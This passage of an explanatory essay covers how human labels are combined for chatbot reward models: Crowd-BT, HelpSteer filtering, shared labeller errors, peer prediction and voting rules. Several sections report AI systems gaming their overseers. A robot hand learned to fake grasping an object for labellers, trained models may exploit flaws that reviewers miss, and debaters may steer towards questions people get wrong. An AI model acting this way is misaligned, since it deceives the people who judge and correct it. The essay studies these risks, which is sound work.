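If A scores one point more than B, P is 0.73. A labeller with a q of 0.9 picks A 68% of the time. A labeller who clicks at random has a q of 0.5 and picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so their labels don't affect the estimated scores. If q is 0, perhaps because someone misread the instructions and always chooses the answer they think is worse, the labeller picks A 27% of the time. Crowd-BT then treats each of their labels as a vote for the other answer, which loses no information.

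Chen and colleagues tested this on 491 documents whose reading level, from grade 1 to grade 12, experts had already established. They paid 624 people to say which of two passages was harder, and collected 12,728 comparisons. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry and 66.9% for taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Estimating reliability helped a little on a task where most labellers were already good, and taking the majority vote first made the results somewhat worse.

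The gain was larger in their simulations with worse labellers. With an average q of 0.67, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 80% to 87%. When most simulated labellers were usually wrong (an average q of 0.33), its accuracy fell to 11% because it produced an almost perfect ranking in reverse order. Using five gold questions to set the starting values raised accuracy to 90%.

Another of their simulations counts against copying ImageNet exactly. They divided 4,000 labels in three ways, and Crowd-BT was right 95% of the time when 4,000 pairs got one label each, 89% when 400 pairs got ten each and 80% when 200 pairs got twenty each. It could judge the labellers without repeated pairs because the same 100 items kept appearing in different pairs.

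Chatbot answers don't usually recur like that, since most of them appear in one comparison and never again. A reward model can provide the missing link. Having learned from everyone's comparisons, it makes a prediction for each new pair, and a developer can see how often a given labeller agrees with it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train the reward model and a trust value t for each labeller together, using

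P(this labeller picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × (r_A − r_B)))

A t of 1 gives the ordinary formula, a t of 0 gives the labeller no influence, and a negative t reverses their labels. Crowd-BT's q describes a different kind of unreliability. A labeller with a q of 0.8 gets one comparison in five wrong even when one answer is far better, as a careless clicker would, whereas a labeller with a low but positive t has trouble only when the answers are close.

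Hosseini and colleagues tested their method, which doesn't need repeated labels, on simulated labellers, some reliable, some random and some who always preferred the worse option. When most labellers were reliable, the method got the direction of the preferences right about 99% of the time. It also trained better controllers than standard methods in four simulated control tasks. But real labellers may not fall into such distinct groups, and the method judges each labeller against what the reward model has learned from the others. If most labellers wrongly believed that green mucus calls for antibiotics, the method would treat a labeller who knew better as less reliable.

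Hosseini and colleagues list several related methods, two of which (RE-PO and RGPO) estimate labellers' reliability when training language models. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) also gives each labeller a separate parameter in a Bradley–Terry model. Its labellers are clinicians answering questions about mental health care, and the aim is to smooth out the labels while keeping important differences between them.

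### What NVIDIA did with disputed answers

The best-documented use of repeated labelling for chatbots is HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's public dataset for training reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Answers had 3.41 labellers on average, so about one in five needed the extra pair. ImageNet similarly collected more votes where the first ones were inconclusive.

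HelpSteer2 differs from ImageNet in how much it discarded. About half of the ratings collected didn't make it into the dataset. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to each other for each sample. Their supplier, Scale AI, removed the work of labellers who often disagreed with the rest, and had at least two people review each rating. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart.

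Agreement improved a great deal. For helpfulness, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the supplier clarified the guidelines and removed poor work, and to 0.791 after the last cut. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement among the rest. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, without looking at the question, at least three will give the same answer, and keeping only those three answers produces perfect agreement.

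The quality of the resulting reward models is better evidence. On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one labeller per answer. The newer dataset also had better answers, different prompts and stricter supervision, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the repeated labels.

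A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to isolating the effect. It asked three to five people to compare the two answers to each prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. It again took the three closest labels and excluded the 10% of pairs where these were more than two points apart. It also excluded the 22% where the average rounded to zero. The second rule removes a pair labelled −1, −1 and 1, even though it has a majority. By the earlier arithmetic, such a majority is as much evidence as a single label, so the rule discards some evidence, though it may not be very good evidence, since all three labellers saw only a slight difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found slight preferences so inconsistent when the question was repeated that it used only strong ones in its tests.

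The reward model trained on the filtered comparisons scored 93.7% on RewardBench. Restoring the 10% of pairs that were widely disputed lowered the score to 92.7%, and also using every label for each pair, instead of the closest three, lowered it to 92.3%. Filtering therefore produced a better model from less data, but the effect is small. Removing the 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, a tiny fraction of the dataset, moved the score from 93.7% to 93.3%, so a difference of 0.4 points could easily be noise. A full point is harder to dismiss. The experiment started with data that already had several labels per pair, so it measures the value of filtering that data and can't show whether the money would have been better spent on new pairs.

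NVIDIA has since used the same procedure on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions, again with three to five labellers each. They excluded a pair if even one labeller said that neither answer was valid. They attribute large disagreements to tasks that were too subjective or to labellers missing something important. The filter removes both kinds of disagreement, though only the second involves a mistake. Their experiments compare models trained on different subjects, such as code and science, and don't test the filter.

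### Reviewing, reweighting or reversing a disputed label

Discarding every disputed comparison can remove a large part of a dataset, including any useful labels in that part. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted pairs where labellers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and about 39% of MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair.

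*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) accepted a label on its role-play data only if at least two experts agreed. In data where people grade both answers as well as choosing between them, it removes only grades that contradict the recorded preference. If one labeller grades the pair "good" and "normal" and another grades it "good" and "bad", both sets of grades stay in because the labellers agree on which answer is better. This avoids treating every difference as an error, but it would miss a misclick that happened to be consistent.

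Reweighting keeps every label but gives doubtful ones less influence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring labellers on their own consistency, for instance when a question is repeated later, in different words or with the answers swapped. The developer would then multiply each labeller's effect on the reward model by that score. Someone with unusual but steady views would keep their full weight, whereas a method based on agreement with others would reduce it. A labeller who was consistently wrong would also keep full weight.

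The most direct evidence that disagreement can find wrong labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which checked existing comparisons against two reward models. It kept the labels that both models supported and reversed those they disputed. People who then reviewed the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, so the labels this pair disputed were usually wrong. The choice of models mattered a great deal. When one of the weaker reward models did the filtering alone, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, which is little better than chance.

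## The view that voting misses mistakes labellers share

Nearly all the methods described so far can find an error only when labellers disagree. When all three labellers share an error, such as the belief about green mucus, the false label looks like one of the most reliable in the data. People who object to voting for this reason accept that it catches misclicks. They worry more about shared errors, because training an AI system on the votes can make those errors more common.

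### Unanimous and wrong

In another example, three labellers each answer the same 1,000 questions, which have two possible answers. On 50 of the questions, all three make the same mistake. On the other 950, each labeller is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Overall, a single label is wrong 14.5% of the time. The table compares these labellers with others who are wrong just as often, but always independently.

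| Questions out of 1,000 (rounded) | Some errors shared | All errors independent |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, right | 693 | 625 |
| Unanimous, wrong | 51 | 3 |
| Split, majority right | 231 | 318 |
| Split, majority wrong | 26 | 54 |

When labellers share some errors, 6.9% of the unanimous labels are wrong, compared with 0.5% when their errors are independent. The majority vote's overall error rate differs much less (7.7% against 5.7%). An expert who rechecks only the split votes misses the unanimous errors, which leaves 51 wrong labels in the data if some errors are shared and 3 if none are.

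More votes don't help with the 50 misleading questions. Seven labellers would still all give the same wrong answer to each of them, but they would be unanimous on only 454 of the other 950, since one slip by any labeller prevents a unanimous vote. The share of unanimous labels that are wrong would rise to 9.9%.

Shared errors also make labellers look more accurate than they are. Labellers in both groups are right 85.5% of the time, but two labellers agree on 83% of questions in the first group and 75% in the second. Estimating accuracy from these agreement rates, as we did for Ann, would give 91% for the first group and 85.5% for the second.

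### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlated opinions are worth. Write n for the number of votes and ρ for the correlation between two labellers' errors. A ρ of 0 means that one labeller's error is no guide to whether another erred too, and a ρ of 1 means that they always err together. Then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging. If n people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent people would do as well as the n correlated ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes how Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, matched the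 two variances and solved for the number of independent experts.

At a ρ of 0.5, three votes count as 1.5 independent votes, ten as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. The total never exceeds 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Clemen and Winkler called the limits in their own model "remarkably low". In the example with 50 misleading questions, ρ is 0.31, so three votes count as 1.85 and the limit is about 3.2.

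Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three leading AI models acting as judges have an effective number of only 1.4, but they warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A second example shows why. Suppose that no question misleads everybody, but about 35% of questions are hard. On those, each labeller independently errs 41% of the time, and nobody errs on the rest. The error rate for single labels is again 14.5% and ρ is again 0.31, so the effective number is also the same.

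Voting gives different results here, though. With three labellers, the majority is wrong on 13% of questions, compared with 7.7% in the first example. But every labeller is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so adding enough labellers would bring the error rate close to zero, whereas in the first example it can never fall below 5%. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell whether more votes would solve the problem.

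### Why training might make shared errors worse

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) accept that people are good at some tasks with no clear written criteria. Their example is deciding whether an image contains a bus, which is the kind of question ImageNet's labellers answer. They are concerned about tasks on which human judgment is "systematically flawed", such as deciding what an experiment shows about the safety of an AI system. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, without evidence for it. Polling more physicists would not have corrected this, but experiments did, beginning with Michelson and Morley's in 1887.

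As AI systems take on harder work, labellers may share more of their mistakes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who must assess a program but can't tell what it will do by reading it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

The view also holds that a trained model learns to exploit these errors. Casper, Davies and colleagues made this argument early on in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They considered carelessness fixable within RLHF, but they described two limitations as fundamental: people judge difficult work badly even with unlimited time, and a model can profit from any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. In one of their examples, a robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp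 an object. The labellers saw flat images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. More labellers would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same images.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, 15% have a flaw that labellers notice, and 5% have a flaw that they all miss. Suppose also that labellers like the answers with the hidden flaw best, as they might like a warm, confident answer that repeats what they already believe about green mucus. If the developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one labellers would rate highest, that answer will almost never have a flaw they notice. But the chance that at least one of the 16 has a hidden flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and whenever that happens, the developer keeps an answer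 with a hidden flaw. Reinforcement learning pushes the model in the same direction, though it doesn't literally choose among 16 answers.

That result depends heavily on labellers preferring answers whose flaws they miss. If they liked these answers exactly as much as good ones, selection would raise their share only from 5% to 5.9%, by removing the visibly flawed answers. So besides labellers missing flaws, the argument requires that the flaws make an answer more attractive or come with something attractive, such as confidence. Casper and colleagues thought this was realistic because models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and people may reward them for it.

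Bowkis and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents that do safety research. Training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they are least likely to catch. Reviewers also share biases, so adding a second reviewer helps less than one might hope. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

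### Gold questions

The usual reply is that developers already check labellers with gold questions, whose answers are known in advance. This works well against careless labellers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory which implies that a good gold question for chatbot comparisons has a near-certain answer and looks like an ordinary item. The paper suggests picking the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident and having experts choose the final set from those.

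They tested the idea on 90 labellers recruited through the website Prolific. Some of the gold questions were real comparisons chosen in this way, and others were obvious survey-style checks such as "Please select the first option". Labellers who answered all the gold questions correctly were also more accurate on the rest of the work, and the gap was larger when the gold questions were real comparisons.

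But requiring a near-certain answer tends to exclude the questions that everyone gets wrong. When such a question is included, its supposedly correct answer may be the shared mistake, as with ImageNet's gold questions. The reward model could have learned the green mucus story, for example, from its training labels. Liu and colleagues' evidence that the reward model picks good questions is that its confident predictions usually match human labels, but they would also match if the model and the labellers shared a misconception.

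A developer can also write gold questions about misconceptions, but, as with ImageNet's quizzes on definitions, only about those that somebody has already noticed.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes only a few labellers know the truth, and the others outvote them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to identify this minority without an answer key. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

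The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also tend to know that most others will get it wrong. The comparison question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

Prelec and colleagues constructed an idealised version of the two questions in which the votes are identical. For Philadelphia, they assume that 2/3 of people would say yes if it were not the capital, and 20/21 would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures and starts out thinking that yes is slightly more likely, at odds of 7 to 5. Each person then treats their own hunch as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Someone whose hunch is yes ends up 2/3 confident in it, and predicts that the share of yes votes will be

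2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86%

Someone whose hunch is no ends up 5/6 confident, and predicts 71%. The Columbia question works in the same way with different starting figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
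| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The surprisingly popular answer is right for both questions. The two questions have the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

The rule also did well with real people, making 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The art questions illustrate a shared bias. Professionals know that most works are cheap, and each allows for this when pricing an unfamiliar piece. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised it only 10% of the time.

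The improvement ranged from 48% fewer errors on state capitals to 14% fewer on general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one that used Mechanical Turk, and its participants mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, which gave the rule little information.

For chatbot comparisons, the rule's main limitation is that it needs at least one panel member who knows the right answer. If everyone votes for B, B has 100% of the votes and can't be less popular than predicted. Even if 30% of all labellers know that antibiotics don't work on viruses, a panel of three will include none of them about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). With ten labellers that falls to 3%, but ten labels and ten predictions for every pair would cost far more than developers usually spend. The rule would make more sense for a small set of important factual questions.

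The rule has not transferred well to panels of language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved that under their assumptions it is no better on average than a majority vote, and proposed an inverse version that did beat majority voting in their tests. They attribute this to models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. Their setup may also contribute. The main analysis assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which rules out most shared errors. They also estimate the models' predictions from how often their answers match over many questions, instead of asking the models for them. Such an average can't include what the informed minority knew about Philadelphia, which was that this particular question has a popular wrong answer.

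### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a person's answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. It is meant to reward honest answers when nobody can check the truth. Prelec and colleagues recommend one such scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, for cases where people might lie about their predictions to help an answer win.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to language models. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is (the target), and estimates it again after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source's score is

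log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the estimate from 25% to 50%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. An uninformative answer leaves the estimate at 25% and scores 0. An answer that lowers it to 10% scores −0.92. Every participant takes a turn in each role, and each participant's scores as a source are averaged.

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, without using any correct answers, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert was about sixty times smaller than the model it helped train. It worked less well to have a model much larger than the expert judge the answers directly. In other tests, models used as direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models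 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

These results are good evidence that the method works against lying, but weaker evidence that it works against honest mistakes, because it rewards participants for reporting what they believe. The proof assumes either that participants start from the same beliefs or that there are many of them with varied beliefs. It covers a participant who deceives alone, but not a group that colludes. A shared misconception has much the same effect as collusion. If most labellers believe the story about green mucus, an answer that repeats it predicts the others' answers very well.

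One way around this is to use what labellers know about other people's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while those who get it wrong usually can't guess what the solvers will say. So a written answer could score well by saying that antibiotics won't help, although many people think green mucus means they will. A labeller who can only click on A or B has no way to mention the common mistake.

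### Expert review of unanimous votes

The most direct remedy is to have an expert check a random sample of all the labels, including the unanimous ones. In the example with 50 misleading questions, a sample of 100 unanimous labels would contain about seven errors, and the chance that it would contain none is less than one in a thousand. If all the errors were independent, that chance would be 61%. A developer can therefore use a modest sample to distinguish these two cases, but it gives only a rough error rate, since seven errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 14%.

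Checking a sample doesn't correct the labels outside it, and correcting them all would mean checking all 744 unanimous questions. But an expert who finds three answers about green mucus in the sample can search the rest of the data for more. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for AI judges, where the developer uses a small set of trusted labels to identify shared mistakes before deciding how to combine votes.

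The timing of the review also matters. In the calculation with 16 answers, an expert would find hidden flaws in 5% of the chatbot's answers sampled before selection and in 56% of the selected answers. A developer who reviews the comparisons only once, before training on them, will miss this increase, so the expert has to keep checking the trained model's answers.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses the same problem in debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and people judge parts of the argument. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Repeating a question averages out random errors, but dealing with systematic errors requires asking different questions. Even if ε is small for ordinary questions, debaters trained to win may steer the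 debate towards questions people get wrong. The proposed safeguard lets the opposing debater overwrite the human answers to a fraction ε of the questions, so that a claim wins only if its argument would survive that many errors.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers to compare with, if the developer knows which questions are likely to come up. That would work for green mucus, where any doctor could correct the labels, but it would not have worked for the aether, because the best available experts believed in it too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, to see whether a method helps non-specialists find errors they would otherwise miss.

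## The view that disagreement is information, not error

Some researchers doubt that many of the questions have a right answer for voting to find. If two answers are both correct but one is curt and the other kind, they think a majority vote throws away the real preferences of the minority.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, base this view on their work with medical sentences. Each worker saw a sentence with two highlighted terms and picked the relation between them, such as "treats" or "causes". Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about a sentence on the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce and people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage wouldn't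 matter, but this is only implied. Hiring more workers wouldn't settle the question, because the sentence is vague.

They turned the votes into a clarity score for each sentence:

clarity = votes for the most popular relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every relation)

All 13 votes for one sentence went to "symptom", which gives it a clarity of 1. Another sentence got four votes for "causes", four for "other" and three for "associated with", so its clarity is 4/√(16 + 16 + 9), or 0.62. Unclear sentences counted for less in training and testing.

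They argue that detailed guidelines, a common remedy for disagreement, raise agreement by forcing people into choices they may not believe. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell an example from UCLA. Researchers there pursued high agreement in a study of television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

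The other remedy is to ask experts. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences. They also tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't state them.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, and they don't work as if they believed it, since they report how accurate the crowd was and remove bad workers. Their test for bad workers is still useful. It flags workers who keep disagreeing with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. This would catch a careless clicker but not people who want sympathy from a chatbot, because they agree with each other. For the same reason, it would also miss people who believe the story about green mucus.

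Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a more moderate position. Human label variation is Plank's term for differences between labels that are all plausible, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank accepts that there is a single true answer to whether an image contains a bird, but not to whether a comment is toxic. Telling errors from real variation is still an open problem, so Plank asks dataset makers to publish every individual label, since these can't be recovered from a majority vote. The habit of reducing labels to a majority vote has proved hard to break, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call it a "consensus trap".

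### What a two-to-one split means

Whether an outvoted labeller made a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles labellers have. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks, and labels should be counted differently in each case.

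| What labellers are there to do | What a 2–1 split means | Is a majority vote right? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | One or more of them misjudged what the designers want | Usually, but the designers can overrule all three |
| Give evidence about a fact | The majority's answer is more likely to be true | Usually |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A very small poll found both views | No, the developer should keep the vote share |
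| Decide as representatives | One side won | Possibly, if the procedure is fair |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extending the designers' judgment. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing labellers. Condorcet's theorem can justify a majority vote on a factual question, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine.

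Offensiveness is different, because it depends on what a community finds offensive. If a third of its members object to a word, the developer wants to know that proportion, which the label "not offensive" omits. Three people are also too few to measure a community's opinion reliably. If 60% of a community holds some view, a random panel of three will vote 2–1 against it 29% of the time.

Labellers with authority are more like a small legislature, where being outvoted doesn't mean being mistaken. Coyne notes that people accept majority rule more readily when they vote on many issues and have a chance to win some of them. A group whose tastes differ from the majority's on every comparison would never win a vote.

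The labellers' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Agreement rates are a reasonable check when labellers are estimating a fact or imitating the designers. But if they are there to represent the public, removing those who disagree excludes the people the developer most needed to hear from.

Coyne doesn't always give the decision to labellers. In this scheme, tone is mostly the developer's business, so a company may decide how sympathetic its chatbot should be without asking anyone. Coyne also doesn't treat every question that involves a fact as factual. Somebody won the 2020 US election, but Coyne would let representatives of the public decide whether a chatbot should say who did or decline to answer.

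### How voting exaggerates a preference

Suppose that 60% of people prefer shorter answers and 40% prefer longer ones. A developer collects many pairs, each with a short answer and a long one that are otherwise equally good. With one label per pair, about 60% of the labels favour the short answer. With three labels per pair and a majority vote, the share rises:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

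If each labeller has a 60% chance of choosing an answer, a majority vote of seven labellers selects it 71% of the time, and a very large panel almost always does. By Condorcet's theorem, this improves accuracy when 60% is the chance that a labeller gets a fact right. But if 60% is the share of people who like short answers, adding labellers makes the data less accurate because the majority vote increasingly overstates that preference.

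A Bradley–Terry reward model learns an exaggerated preference when it is trained on majority votes. Its reward gap between short and long answers converges to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, with single labels, and to ln(0.648/0.352), or 0.61, with majorities of three.

Reinforcement learning exaggerates the preference further. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for an ideally trained chatbot. The probability of each answer is proportional to its probability before this training, multiplied by exp(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. The last column of the table assumes β = 5 and a chatbot that originally wrote short and long answers equally often.

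| Labels per pair | Majority votes for the short answer | Learned gap | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 | 95% |
| 7 | 71% | 0.90 | 99% |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 | almost 100% |

The 40% who like longer answers would get a longer answer 12% of the time with single labels and 5% of the time with majorities of three. Voting makes things worse for them, but most of their loss comes from the reinforcement learning. With a β of 1 and single labels, the chatbot would write short answers exactly 60% of the time.

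### One score for people who disagree

A developer who skips the vote and fits the reward model to every label avoids the first of these exaggerations. But the model still has to give each answer a single score, and people with different tastes don't share one set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. (The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any answer any score.)

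Suppose there are three correct answers to the person with a cold. A is short, B adds some sympathy, and C is a wordier copy of B. Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though most people prefer A to both of the others. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair first, A wins both contests and ranks first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another classic voting rule, Copeland's, and write that many prominent AI projects have used it by reducing votes to majority labels.

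B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second. But it wins only because the developer included C. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. C is nobody's favourite answer, but B gets credit for beating it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that this is likely to be common with chatbots, which often produce near-copies of the same answer.

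Borda count also rewards lying. If the people who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise only to 50%, so A would win.

No voting rule is free of such problems. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options and three respectable rules produce three different winners. C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves circular majorities by ignoring the narrowest win. They argue that RLHF already uses a voting rule that nobody chose. They propose that a jury of labellers rank each set of answers, and that the rankings be combined by a rule the developer has chosen openly and can defend.

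A better rule still wouldn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from poorer families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% of users who are well off and 10 to each of the rest. Its average worth is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 per user, but users would vote against it four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also don't think maximising the average is always safe, because it could give too much weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

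### Several acceptable answers

A comparison forces labellers to choose even when they would be happy with either answer. *Hidden Consensus* removed that requirement by asking labellers to mark each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Twenty people in Malaysia judged AI answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged each answer. The paper opens with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

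On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one answer. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded others that most people also accepted. The paper argues that RLHF routinely does this, and that in a country with several cultures the discarded answers may reflect a legitimate point of view.

The argument is sound, but the 79% is weak evidence for it. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer, so the figure may show only that people were lenient.

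The same problem affects the paper's finding that choosing one winner exaggerates the differences between answers. The answers labelled A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although majorities accepted them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. Ties are common with only three judges, and the paper's definition of a winner allows any rule for breaking them. If judges approved answers at random and ties went to the earlier letter, A, B and C would win on about 56, 31 and 19 prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some discarded answers had coherent local or practical arguments behind them.

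ImageNet's yes-or-no format could help with chatbot comparisons if labellers also judged whether each answer is acceptable. If three labellers split 2–1 over which answer is better but all accept both, they probably differ in taste. If the outvoted labeller marks the winning answer unacceptable, someone should find out why.

### Keeping the minority's labels

The simplest alternative to a majority label is the vote share. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses vote shares for online posts, so two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" become 0.67 and 0.33. In the example of short and long answers, the shares would average 60% however many people judged each pair, and the learned gap would stay at 0.41. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref similarly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares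 keeping individual labels to how courts rule by majority but record dissenting opinions.

According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), vote shares have improved predictions in several settings, although single labels remain more common. But the improvement isn't dependable. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using either vote shares or each person's own labels, and compared them with models trained on majority labels. The overall match with labellers changed reliably in only 5 of 16 comparisons. The training labels mainly affected which comments the predictions matched labellers on.

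A vote share also doesn't record who disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) trains a model to predict how each individual labeller would judge a new comment. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws matching juries from the labellers in the data, predicts their votes and reports a typical verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, they included 2.9 times as many non-white members as the juries implied by the original dataset. Using the moderators' juries reversed 14% of the classifications. The model also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

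Gordon and colleagues make it explicit whose views count, but somebody still has to choose, and a developer could pick a jury to get the verdict it wants. The jurors' votes are also only predictions of what real people would say.

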